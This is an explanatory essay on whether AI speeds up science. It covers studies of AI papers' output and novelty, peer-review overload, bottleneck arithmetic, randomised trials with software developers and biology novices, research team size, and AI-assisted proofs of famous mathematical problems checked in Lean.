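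Selection could explain most of the threefold gap in papers. Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published at least one AI paper as an AI user, which favours prolific people, as the word test did among social scientists. If each paper had a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper, someone with ten papers would have a 7% chance of counting as a user, and someone with 30 papers a 20% chance. Large, well-funded laboratories may also adopt new methods sooner.

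A supplementary test by Hao and colleagues points the same way. It compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had a similar early record but never used it. By the tenth year the AI users were publishing 9.6% more papers and receiving 24% more citations. These gains are far smaller than the headline figures, and even they may be too high, because scientists who went on to publish little were less likely to publish an AI paper and so more likely to end up in the comparison group. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but concede that they cannot fully establish cause.

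### Less ground covered

To measure the range of topics, the team used software that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from a field and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest point. After 1,000 such draws, the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

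This result compares papers that use AI with papers that do not, so it does not show that science as a whole covers less ground than before. Adding AI papers to the others cannot shrink the area they cover together. The field loses breadth only if AI users would otherwise have worked on something more unusual. AI papers may also look alike partly because they describe the same methods in the same words. It is uncertain how much harm a narrower range does, because Hao and colleagues found almost no link between a subfield's breadth and how often researchers cited its papers.

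They also found that papers building on the same AI research cite one another 22% less often than papers building on the same non-AI research. If ten papers cite the same work, they form 45 pairs, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. A 22% drop would mean, for example, seven such citations instead of nine. Researchers who do not read one another's work are more likely to repeat it.

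Economists distinguish the private return to an activity, which goes to the person who does it, from the social return, which goes to everyone. Suppose 100 scientists each publish one paper a year, 50 on data-rich questions and 50 on data-poor ones, and every paper reports a different finding. A new AI tool lets anyone who works on the data-rich questions publish three papers a year, but those questions can yield only 100 new findings a year. Forty scientists switch to the data-rich questions. Now 90 people write 270 papers on those questions, and the other ten still write one paper each.

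The number of papers has risen from 100 to 280, but the number of findings only from 100 to 110. With 34 scientists on the data-rich questions and 66 on the others, the field would have made 166 findings. No scientist has a reason to switch, since anyone who leaves the crowded questions goes from three papers a year to one. This kind of crowding lowers λ in the knowledge production function.

Hao and colleagues found that AI use was more common in topics whose papers often mentioned data, and that this link strengthened with each generation of AI. A topic's earlier citations and funding made almost no difference. But a tool that supplies data on a topic that had little can draw researchers to it. For example, Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold drew biologists towards neglected proteins.

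### Production and progress

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, argue that AI could slow scientific progress even while it helps individual scientists. The number of papers has grown exponentially for decades while measures of progress have stayed flat or fallen, which they call the production-progress paradox. They infer that something other than a shortage of papers limits progress. Universities reward people for publishing a lot, and AI makes publishing easier without removing that limit, so they expect the gap between papers and progress to widen.

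They also expect extra papers to do harm. Researchers who use machine learning without understanding its pitfalls publish results that do not hold up, and a review by the same group found more than 600 affected papers. They write that science is better than markets at rewarding truth but worse at reacting to technological shocks.

The paradox is weaker evidence than it looks. If β is above zero, the number of papers would have to grow quickly just to keep progress steady, so the additional papers might have kept progress from slowing further. Some measures of progress, including the disruption index, are also disputed. Even setting the paradox aside, a tool that speeds up only writing will do little for a field that lacks good data or good questions.

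The best argument that computing adds to knowledge, and not only to the number of papers, is that faster routine work leaves researchers time for harder questions. The specialists who no longer had to program their own motion sensors used the time to work on new topics. Language models may also widen what researchers read, since the preprint authors whom Kusumegi and colleagues classed as users of these models cited newer and less famous papers.

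Whether scientists spend the saved hours this way depends on their incentives. A postdoctoral researcher whose next job depends on their publication count has good reason to write another paper. Nobody has measured how scientists divide the time AI saves them.

Castellacci and colleagues add a longer-term concern. Students learn to do research by writing poor drafts and fixing broken code, and AI can now do both for them. A laboratory that uses AI for this work may publish more this year but train fewer capable researchers for the next decade. The small number of junior authors on AI papers is consistent with this concern, although those teams may simply have needed fewer people.

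### Whether AI papers are more novel

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reach a more favourable result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* They compared 697,551 papers that used AI as a research method with 430,165 that did not, all from 2004 to 2024, and measured novelty in two ways. A paper counted as an unusual combination if it ranked in the top 10% of its field for citing journals that authors rarely cite together. It counted as introducing a new concept if its title or abstract contained a phrase that had never appeared before and a later paper reused that phrase.

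They also sorted the AI papers by whether the researchers had applied an existing AI model, adapted a model to their own problem, or developed new AI methods. The table gives the difference from papers without AI, in percentage points, after adjusting for field, year, team size and similar factors.

| Use of AI | Unusual combination | New concept | Top 10% for citations over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
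| All AI papers | +16.1 | +5.0 | +9.6 |
| Applied an existing model | +19.1 | +2.3 | +8.7 |
| Adapted a model | +12.0 | +10.2 | +11.6 |
| Developed AI methods | +10.3 | +7.3 | +8.6 |

Ding, Lawson and Shapira then averaged each paper's ranks for novelty and citations, and called the top tenth creative. AI papers were 4.8 to 11.6 percentage points more likely to be creative by this measure, depending on the type of novelty and the period over which the researchers counted citations.

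They point out that the largest number in the table may mostly reflect the mechanics of citation. A biologist who uses image-recognition software on cells has to cite both computer science and biology, which makes the references look unusual whatever the paper found. A paper is less likely to score well on new concepts by accident, and applying an existing model brings only a small gain on that measure. Before the adjustments, 18% of papers applying an existing model introduced a new phrase, compared with 22% of papers without AI.

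The same mechanical effect may help reconcile this study with the narrower range that Hao and colleagues found, because a shared set of methods could make AI papers resemble one another while making each look unusual in its own field. Neither study can rule out that better scientists adopt AI sooner, and neither covers much of the chatbot era. Ding, Lawson and Shapira also could not observe whether anyone used a model for writing or for ideas.

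Evidence on that use is scarcer and less encouraging. The study that looked for signs of LLMs in US grant descriptions also found that proposals written with AI were more likely to win funding from the National Institutes of Health but differed less from earlier research.

### The cost of checking

Only sound results add to the stock of knowledge, so checking is itself an input to research. Most checking relies on peer review, in which a few unpaid experts read each paper. The strain on peer review is easiest to see at machine learning conferences, which publish their numbers.

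The counts below come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) and Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei's *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). NeurIPS and ICLR are among the largest of these conferences. An area chair is a senior researcher who oversees the reviewers and recommends a decision.

| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers listed | Submissions per area chair |
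|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | 8,950 | 11.6 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 14.1 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | – |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 11.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 13.0 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | – | – |

In 2025 the number of reviewers at ICLR and NeurIPS grew faster than submissions, but the number of area chairs did not. In 2026 ICLR's submissions grew by 68% and its list of reviewers by only 18%. Submissions for ICLR 2027 seem likely to exceed 60,000. These counts do not show that AI caused the growth, since the field was booming anyway. NeurIPS submissions were already growing by about 24% a year from 2021 to 2025.

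Researchers in other fields report similar pressure. According to *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026), panels at the European Research Council, which funds research across Europe, now handle more than 250 proposals each, up from between 50 and 150. In a survey of software engineers, *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), one respondent planned to turn down every review in 2026 unless the topic was fascinating.

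Arbuzov and colleagues allow two hours for a proper review and three reviews for each paper. On that basis, reviewing for NeurIPS took about 184,000 hours of expert time in 2026, or about 24 hours for every paper accepted. Six hours of reviewing adds 0.6% to the work on a paper that took 1,000 hours to produce. If AI cuts production to 40 hours, reviewing adds 15%, and the author does none of it.

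Reviewing is also unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same sample of papers, and the second rejected about half of what the first had accepted. In a model by Arbuzov and colleagues that reproduces this level of disagreement, a paper from the bottom half of submissions has a 5% chance of acceptance. Somebody who submits five such papers has a 23% chance of getting at least one accepted. Submitting many weak papers becomes more attractive as papers become easier to write.

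Fully automated research is an extreme case of the problem. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that produced 166 complete papers on AI topics. Of the 140 that reviewers scored, only 16 (11.4%) averaged at least six on a scale like ICLR's, where six means just good enough to accept. At six hours of reviewing per paper, finding each of those 16 would take about 52 hours.

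Overlapping papers add to the load. The same survey cites a check of 3,465 studies based on a large American health survey, which found that 411 were effectively redundant. It also cites an estimate by Knight that ICLR submissions grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and 59% a year afterwards, while acceptance became a weaker predictor of later citations. Possible reasons are that reviewers are overstretched and that polished prose no longer signals careful work.

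Conferences have responded by limiting submissions. ICLR has set a cap of 20 papers per author for 2027, but fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded that number the year before. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, ICLR's new rule for first-time authors saves only about 4% of reviewing time. They propose that reviewers first rank short summaries and then read only the most promising papers in full. In the simulation, this takes little more than half the reviewing time and selects better papers, but the simulation assumes that people can judge a summary about as reliably as a whole paper.

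AI can also make papers easier to check. The 2026 conference of AAAI, an AI research association, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review an additional AI review within a day. Many survey respondents preferred these reviews to human ones on technical accuracy. ICLR (2026) offered authors a Google tool that looks for mistakes before they submit. When ICML, another large machine learning conference, tried it, 35.4% of the responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These are the opinions of people who chose to answer, and the conference and Google made the announcement jointly.

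Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 that assigned reviewers either to a policy allowing limited use of language models or to a complete ban. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer where some use was allowed. But 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, so the two groups differed less than the organisers intended. The experiment also did not check whether decisions were correct, so it cannot show whether either group caught more errors.

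Software can verify a whole mathematical proof, but in other fields checking a result may mean repeating an experiment, and reading faster does not make that easier. Even errors that are easy to catch get through if nobody looks for them. Checking that a cited paper exists takes seconds, yet an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which Castellacci and colleagues cite, found one invented reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023.

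## Why faster tasks do not make whole projects equally fast

Peer review is one of the tasks that can hold up research. Researchers also have to choose the question, find the money, set up the equipment, wait for the experiment to finish and agree with co-authors about what the results mean. AI speeds up some of these tasks far more than others, and the slow ones limit how much faster the whole project can go.

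### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 40 on coding and drafting and 60 on everything else. If a new tool makes the coding and drafting ten times faster, those 40 days become four and the other 60 do not change. The project then takes 64 days, which is about 1.56 times as fast.

If a share f of a project's time goes on tasks that become k times faster, then

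speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With f at 0.4, the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, because the other 60 days would remain even if coding and drafting took no time. Doing those tasks 100 times faster instead of ten would save only another 3.6 days, while halving the other 60 days would save 30.

The formula leaves out the work that a tool creates. People have to write instructions for an AI model, wait for it and check what it produces. If that adds 20 days, the project takes 84 days and is 1.19 times as fast as it would be without the tool. If it adds 40 days, the project takes 104 days, which is longer than without it.

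The formula also assumes that the project needs the same amount of every task as before, which is often untrue. A chemist whose simulations have become ten times cheaper might simulate many more molecules and run fewer experiments. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, no task can stand in for any other, and the bottleneck formula holds exactly. Writing σ for the elasticity, the general version is

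speed-up = ((1 − f) + f · k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

except at σ = 1, where the speed-up is k^f. For the same project, with 40% of its time on tasks that a tool speeds up, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up if the tool is 10 times faster | Highest possible speed-up | Share of time then spent on the fast tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.78 | 17% |
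| 1 | 2.51 | No limit | 40% |
| 2 | 4.60 | No limit | 87% |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, people who get the tool move their effort to the slow tasks, and the gain has a ceiling. If it is above 1, they do so much more of the fast work that the slow tasks no longer limit the gain much. Economists disagree about the elasticity for AI laboratories, where computing power may be the scarce input, and for whole economies.

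### Trials with software developers

Most research now involves some programming, which is easier to time than thinking. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in projects they had worked on for about five years. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, language models from Anthropic.

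The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Economists and machine learning researchers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 38–39%.

Those models are long out of date, and the slowdown is a poor guide to what developers can do today. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the evidence for AI's benefits comes from asking people how much time it saves them.

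METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The uncertainty was wide, with a range for the returning developers from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown.

METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would take it away for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

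Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight others that each take five hours with or without AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial shows no saving. The bias grows as the tools improve, because more people refuse to work without them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some of the keenest users. Developers who left an agent running while they worked on something else also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

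METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them to use Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single, easily scored task. It compared one model with another, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

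Surveys are cheaper than trials but depend on people's judgement. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. They reported a median speedup from AI of three times, but a median increase in the value of their work of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive dashboard for a small dataset. The dashboard might take a day by hand and ten minutes with AI, but it adds very little to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

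### From lines of code to finished programs

In software, researchers can see where a gain disappears because developers leave a record at each stage. Developers write lines of code in files and bundle their changes into a "commit". They then open a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the changes before merging them into the project. Eventually they publish a release that other people can install.

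In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

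They explain the results with an equation for how much of a gain survives from one stage to the next. If output at one stage rises by a factor G while people put the same effort into the next stage, output there rises by

(0.75 · G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. The table compares this equation's predictions for autocomplete with Demirer and colleagues' measurements, and adds the measured effect of all three kinds of tool.

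| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | All three kinds of tool, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +30% |

The equation fits well, but Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to match these figures, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The drop from 180% more commits to 30% more releases does not depend on the equation.

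Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they become busy, which would inflate all these gains. To check, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools without AI. Commits rose sharply when developers adopted them, but one tool had no lasting gain and the other had a lasting gain of 23%. The lasting gain from agents that work alongside the developer was 109%, so busy periods can account for only part of it.

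More software does not necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found that since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen on three and changed little on the fourth. Total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found the same pressure growing at one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. Among the 802 developers studied, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

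AI may not have caused all of the doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attribute a 1.46-fold rise to each person's own use of AI. The rest came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once, perhaps because of better models or for some other reason. The gain from adopting AI was 44% in code begun since 2022 but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older code. That may help explain why the developers in METR's first trial, who worked on large and mature projects, did so badly.

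The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their data would not show slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

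Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. In a research laboratory, that spending would count as research effort, so research productivity would rise by less than output per person.

Most companies do not seem to have removed the review bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that coding gains only partly reached final output. With AI agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often sent the code back for changes. *Who is using AI to code*, published earlier, in *Science* in February 2026, estimated that AI had raised developers' output by 3.6%, a smaller gain still. That study used a program trained to recognise AI-written code, which found it in about 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

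### Work at the laboratory bench

In a laboratory, the remaining tasks are often physical. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models could help beginners with such tasks, partly out of concern that the models might help people make dangerous viruses. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience tried to complete biology tasks without a teacher. The researchers randomly gave each person either internet access alone or internet access plus the leading language models. At the start these were Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and several OpenAI models including o3 and GPT-4.5. That group could also use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out during the trial.

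The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it cannot rule out a useful gain. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

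The models helped most with growing cells. About 69% of the people who had them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Even if the difference is real, with success at the other two tasks unchanged it would raise the completion rate for the whole sequence only from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one more person among 77.

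Assembling DNA went worse because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Trained biologists would probably get more from the same models, because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Models have also improved a great deal since the trial. The trial is better evidence of how much of laboratory work cannot be done through a chatbot than of how much AI helps scientists now.

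### Larger teams, then smaller ones

Research groups can respond to a faster tool by doing the same project with fewer people or by attempting a bigger one. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied proposals to a large international funding agency, including those the agency rejected. Projects that used AI had larger teams, covered a broader set of tasks and put more of their budget into people. In the short run their scientific results were only modestly better, and the best-performing projects accounted for most of the improvement.

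Hosseinioun and colleagues see this as an early stage in the adoption of a technology that brings benefits only after people reorganise their work around it. For similar reasons, factories and offices took years to benefit from computers. But ambitious applicants may be more likely to propose both AI and a large team, in which case AI did not cause the larger teams.

The finding seems to contradict Hao and colleagues, who found that papers using AI had fewer authors. However, they counted authors on papers published over several decades, not staff in funding proposals. Language models may also change teams differently from older AI methods. According to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), as these models have spread, fewer people have taken part in each research activity and specialisation has increased, mostly in newly formed teams, while established teams have largely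 kept their habits.

A team can grow even as each activity needs fewer people. Suppose a project has four activities with three people on each, and everyone works on two of them. That takes six people. If AI lets one person handle each activity, but the project expands to eight activities and each person works on only one, the project needs eight people.

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, offers a model in which teams grow at first and shrink later. A laboratory has one leader, who supplies the judgement, and members who carry out the work. When AI takes over some of that work, each project gets cheaper and the laboratory takes on more of them, but each project also needs fewer people. If people could in principle hand over every task except the leader's, the team is largest when the share of the members' work that AI does reaches

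s = (η − r) / (η · (1 − r))

where r is the cost of an AI task relative to a human one and η is the percentage by which the laboratory's output rises when it does 1% more work. With Fourie's example values of η = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the peak comes when AI does 93% of the work. A laboratory that starts with four members would have about nine when AI does half the work, 26 at the peak, 17 when AI does 98%, and none at all when it does everything.

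At the peak, the laboratory would spend nearly 15 times as much as at the start. If its grant stayed the same size, it would shrink from four members to about 3.6 when AI does half the work, and would keep shrinking. Fourie's model therefore fits a university group with a fixed budget less well than a company that can expand when research gets cheaper.

Fourie expects fields with the fewest human-only tasks to peak first. For algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science, the median forecast is 2027 if laboratories adopt AI as soon as it is capable and 2028 if adoption lags. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100%, only half of the simulations show a peak. Fourie also followed 2,279 senior researchers and found no detectable effect of AI on their number of co-authors up to December 2025. The model predicts this for a period when few researchers used coding agents, but there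 is no evidence yet for the turning point.

### Bottlenecks that move

The bottleneck formula predicts much larger gains once AI takes over most of a project. If a tool that works ten times faster covers 40% of the time, the project runs 1.56 times as fast. At 80% it runs 3.6 times as fast, at 90% 5.3 times, and at 100% ten times. More than half of the possible gain comes from the last tenth of the work, so small gains from tools that do part of the job are a poor guide to the gains from tools that do nearly all of it.

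Some of the 2026 evidence suggests that AI is taking on more stages of software development. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete raised the number of pull requests by 11%, and agents that work alone raised it by a further 72% because they produce whole pull requests. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow as AI takes on later stages. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its reviewing to AI, and the share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise.

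AI may next take over some of the planning that currently makes AI projects larger. The activities that grew most in the AI projects studied by Hosseinioun and colleagues included coming up with ideas and designing experiments, and language models are increasingly able to help with both. Demirer and colleagues are more cautious about creative work. In their model, AI can propose designs, but a person still has to judge them and choose among them.

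Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, examined 7,524 changes made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. It had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that was estimated to need more than 24 hours. As with the dashboard, these estimates do not measure the value of the work.

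The strongest evidence that bottlenecks can be overcome comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

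All of this evidence comes from software, where an agent can try something, see whether it works and try again within minutes. Hong and colleagues note that their trial did not test language models connected to automated laboratory equipment, which might remove some of the physical work that their beginners failed at. Robots could pipette faster and work through the night, but cells would still need days to grow and patients months to respond to a treatment. If waiting that nobody can shorten takes up 5% of a project's time, the project can run at most 20 times as fast, and if it takes up 30%, at most 3.3 times as fast.

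## Mathematics and theoretical computer science, where proofs can be checked by machine

Mathematicians don't need to run laboratory experiments or follow patients, and a computer can check a proof if somebody writes out every step. Experiments and the checking of results, two common bottlenecks in research, are therefore weak constraints in mathematics and in theoretical computer science, which uses proofs to work out what computers can and cannot do efficiently.

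Suppose a theorem takes a mathematician 100 days: 70 to find a proof, 20 to check it and 10 to write it up. A tool that makes only finding the proof ten times faster cuts the total to 37 days, a speed-up of 2.7 times. If checking also becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3 times.

In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have reached any one of these results with a few months' work. Experts had failed for decades to solve the problems that AI settled in 2026.

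### Five famous problems

The first to fall was about points on a plane. If n points stand in a row, one unit apart, n − 1 pairs are exactly one unit apart. A square grid has nearly 2n such pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any ε above zero the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

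The Jacobian conjecture concerns sets of polynomial formulas that turn n numbers into n other numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the formulas stretch space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, another set of polynomials can undo the formulas. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false when n is three or more. Checking it means working out the determinant and showing that two inputs give the same output, which no formula could undo. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

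On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a network of variables in which the value at one end of a link determines the value required at the other. The proof shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which almost all links can hold at once from networks in which almost none can, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. An algorithm from the 1990s divides a network into two groups and is guaranteed to cut at least 87.8% as many links as the best possible division. The proof implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof contains a completely new construction.

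Three weeks later OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions on up to three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, which is more than 10^30 for 100 variables. Faster algorithms were already known, but under the hypothesis the time any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than n, but P versus NP remains open.

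The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. It states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, has a real part of one half. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

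### How much of the work people did

Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for months. He started with an easier setting, then steered Claude towards one that might let them combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Earlier, another staff member had simply asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. The attempt failed but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

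People did much less of the work on 3-SAT. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic's own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that OpenAI also released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Many of the write-ups had unclear proofs or incomplete citations, so mathematicians set up a shared repository to revise them. If each took a specialist a week, revising them all would take one person more than seven years.

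### What a machine check covers

In Lean, a mathematician writes every definition and every step as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows. A shared library, Mathlib, supplies more than a million lines of standard mathematics. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about an AI-made Lean proof, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, goes through:

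- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The wording of the statement matters because a proof of an easier theorem could be presented as a proof of a famous one. Experts had already vetted a version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit his proof. Verification took about a day. Dozens of people compiled his code and got identical files. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the Mathlib statement, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude wrote one of these checkers, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026),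 but Lean's own kernel and third-party checkers also accepted the proof.

People read proofs much more slowly. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proof of the hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it went online, Vakil added that several people using AI models had found problems in it.

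A Lean check covers only the Lean code. Torres also describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. They found that the accompanying Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so the successful check was no evidence that the written argument was sound. By mid-November nobody had run Buzzard's last two tests on many of OpenAI's October results.

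### From finding proofs to checking them

On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points in a network. It uses no randomness and runs in linear time, so a network with twice as many possible links takes about twice as long. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

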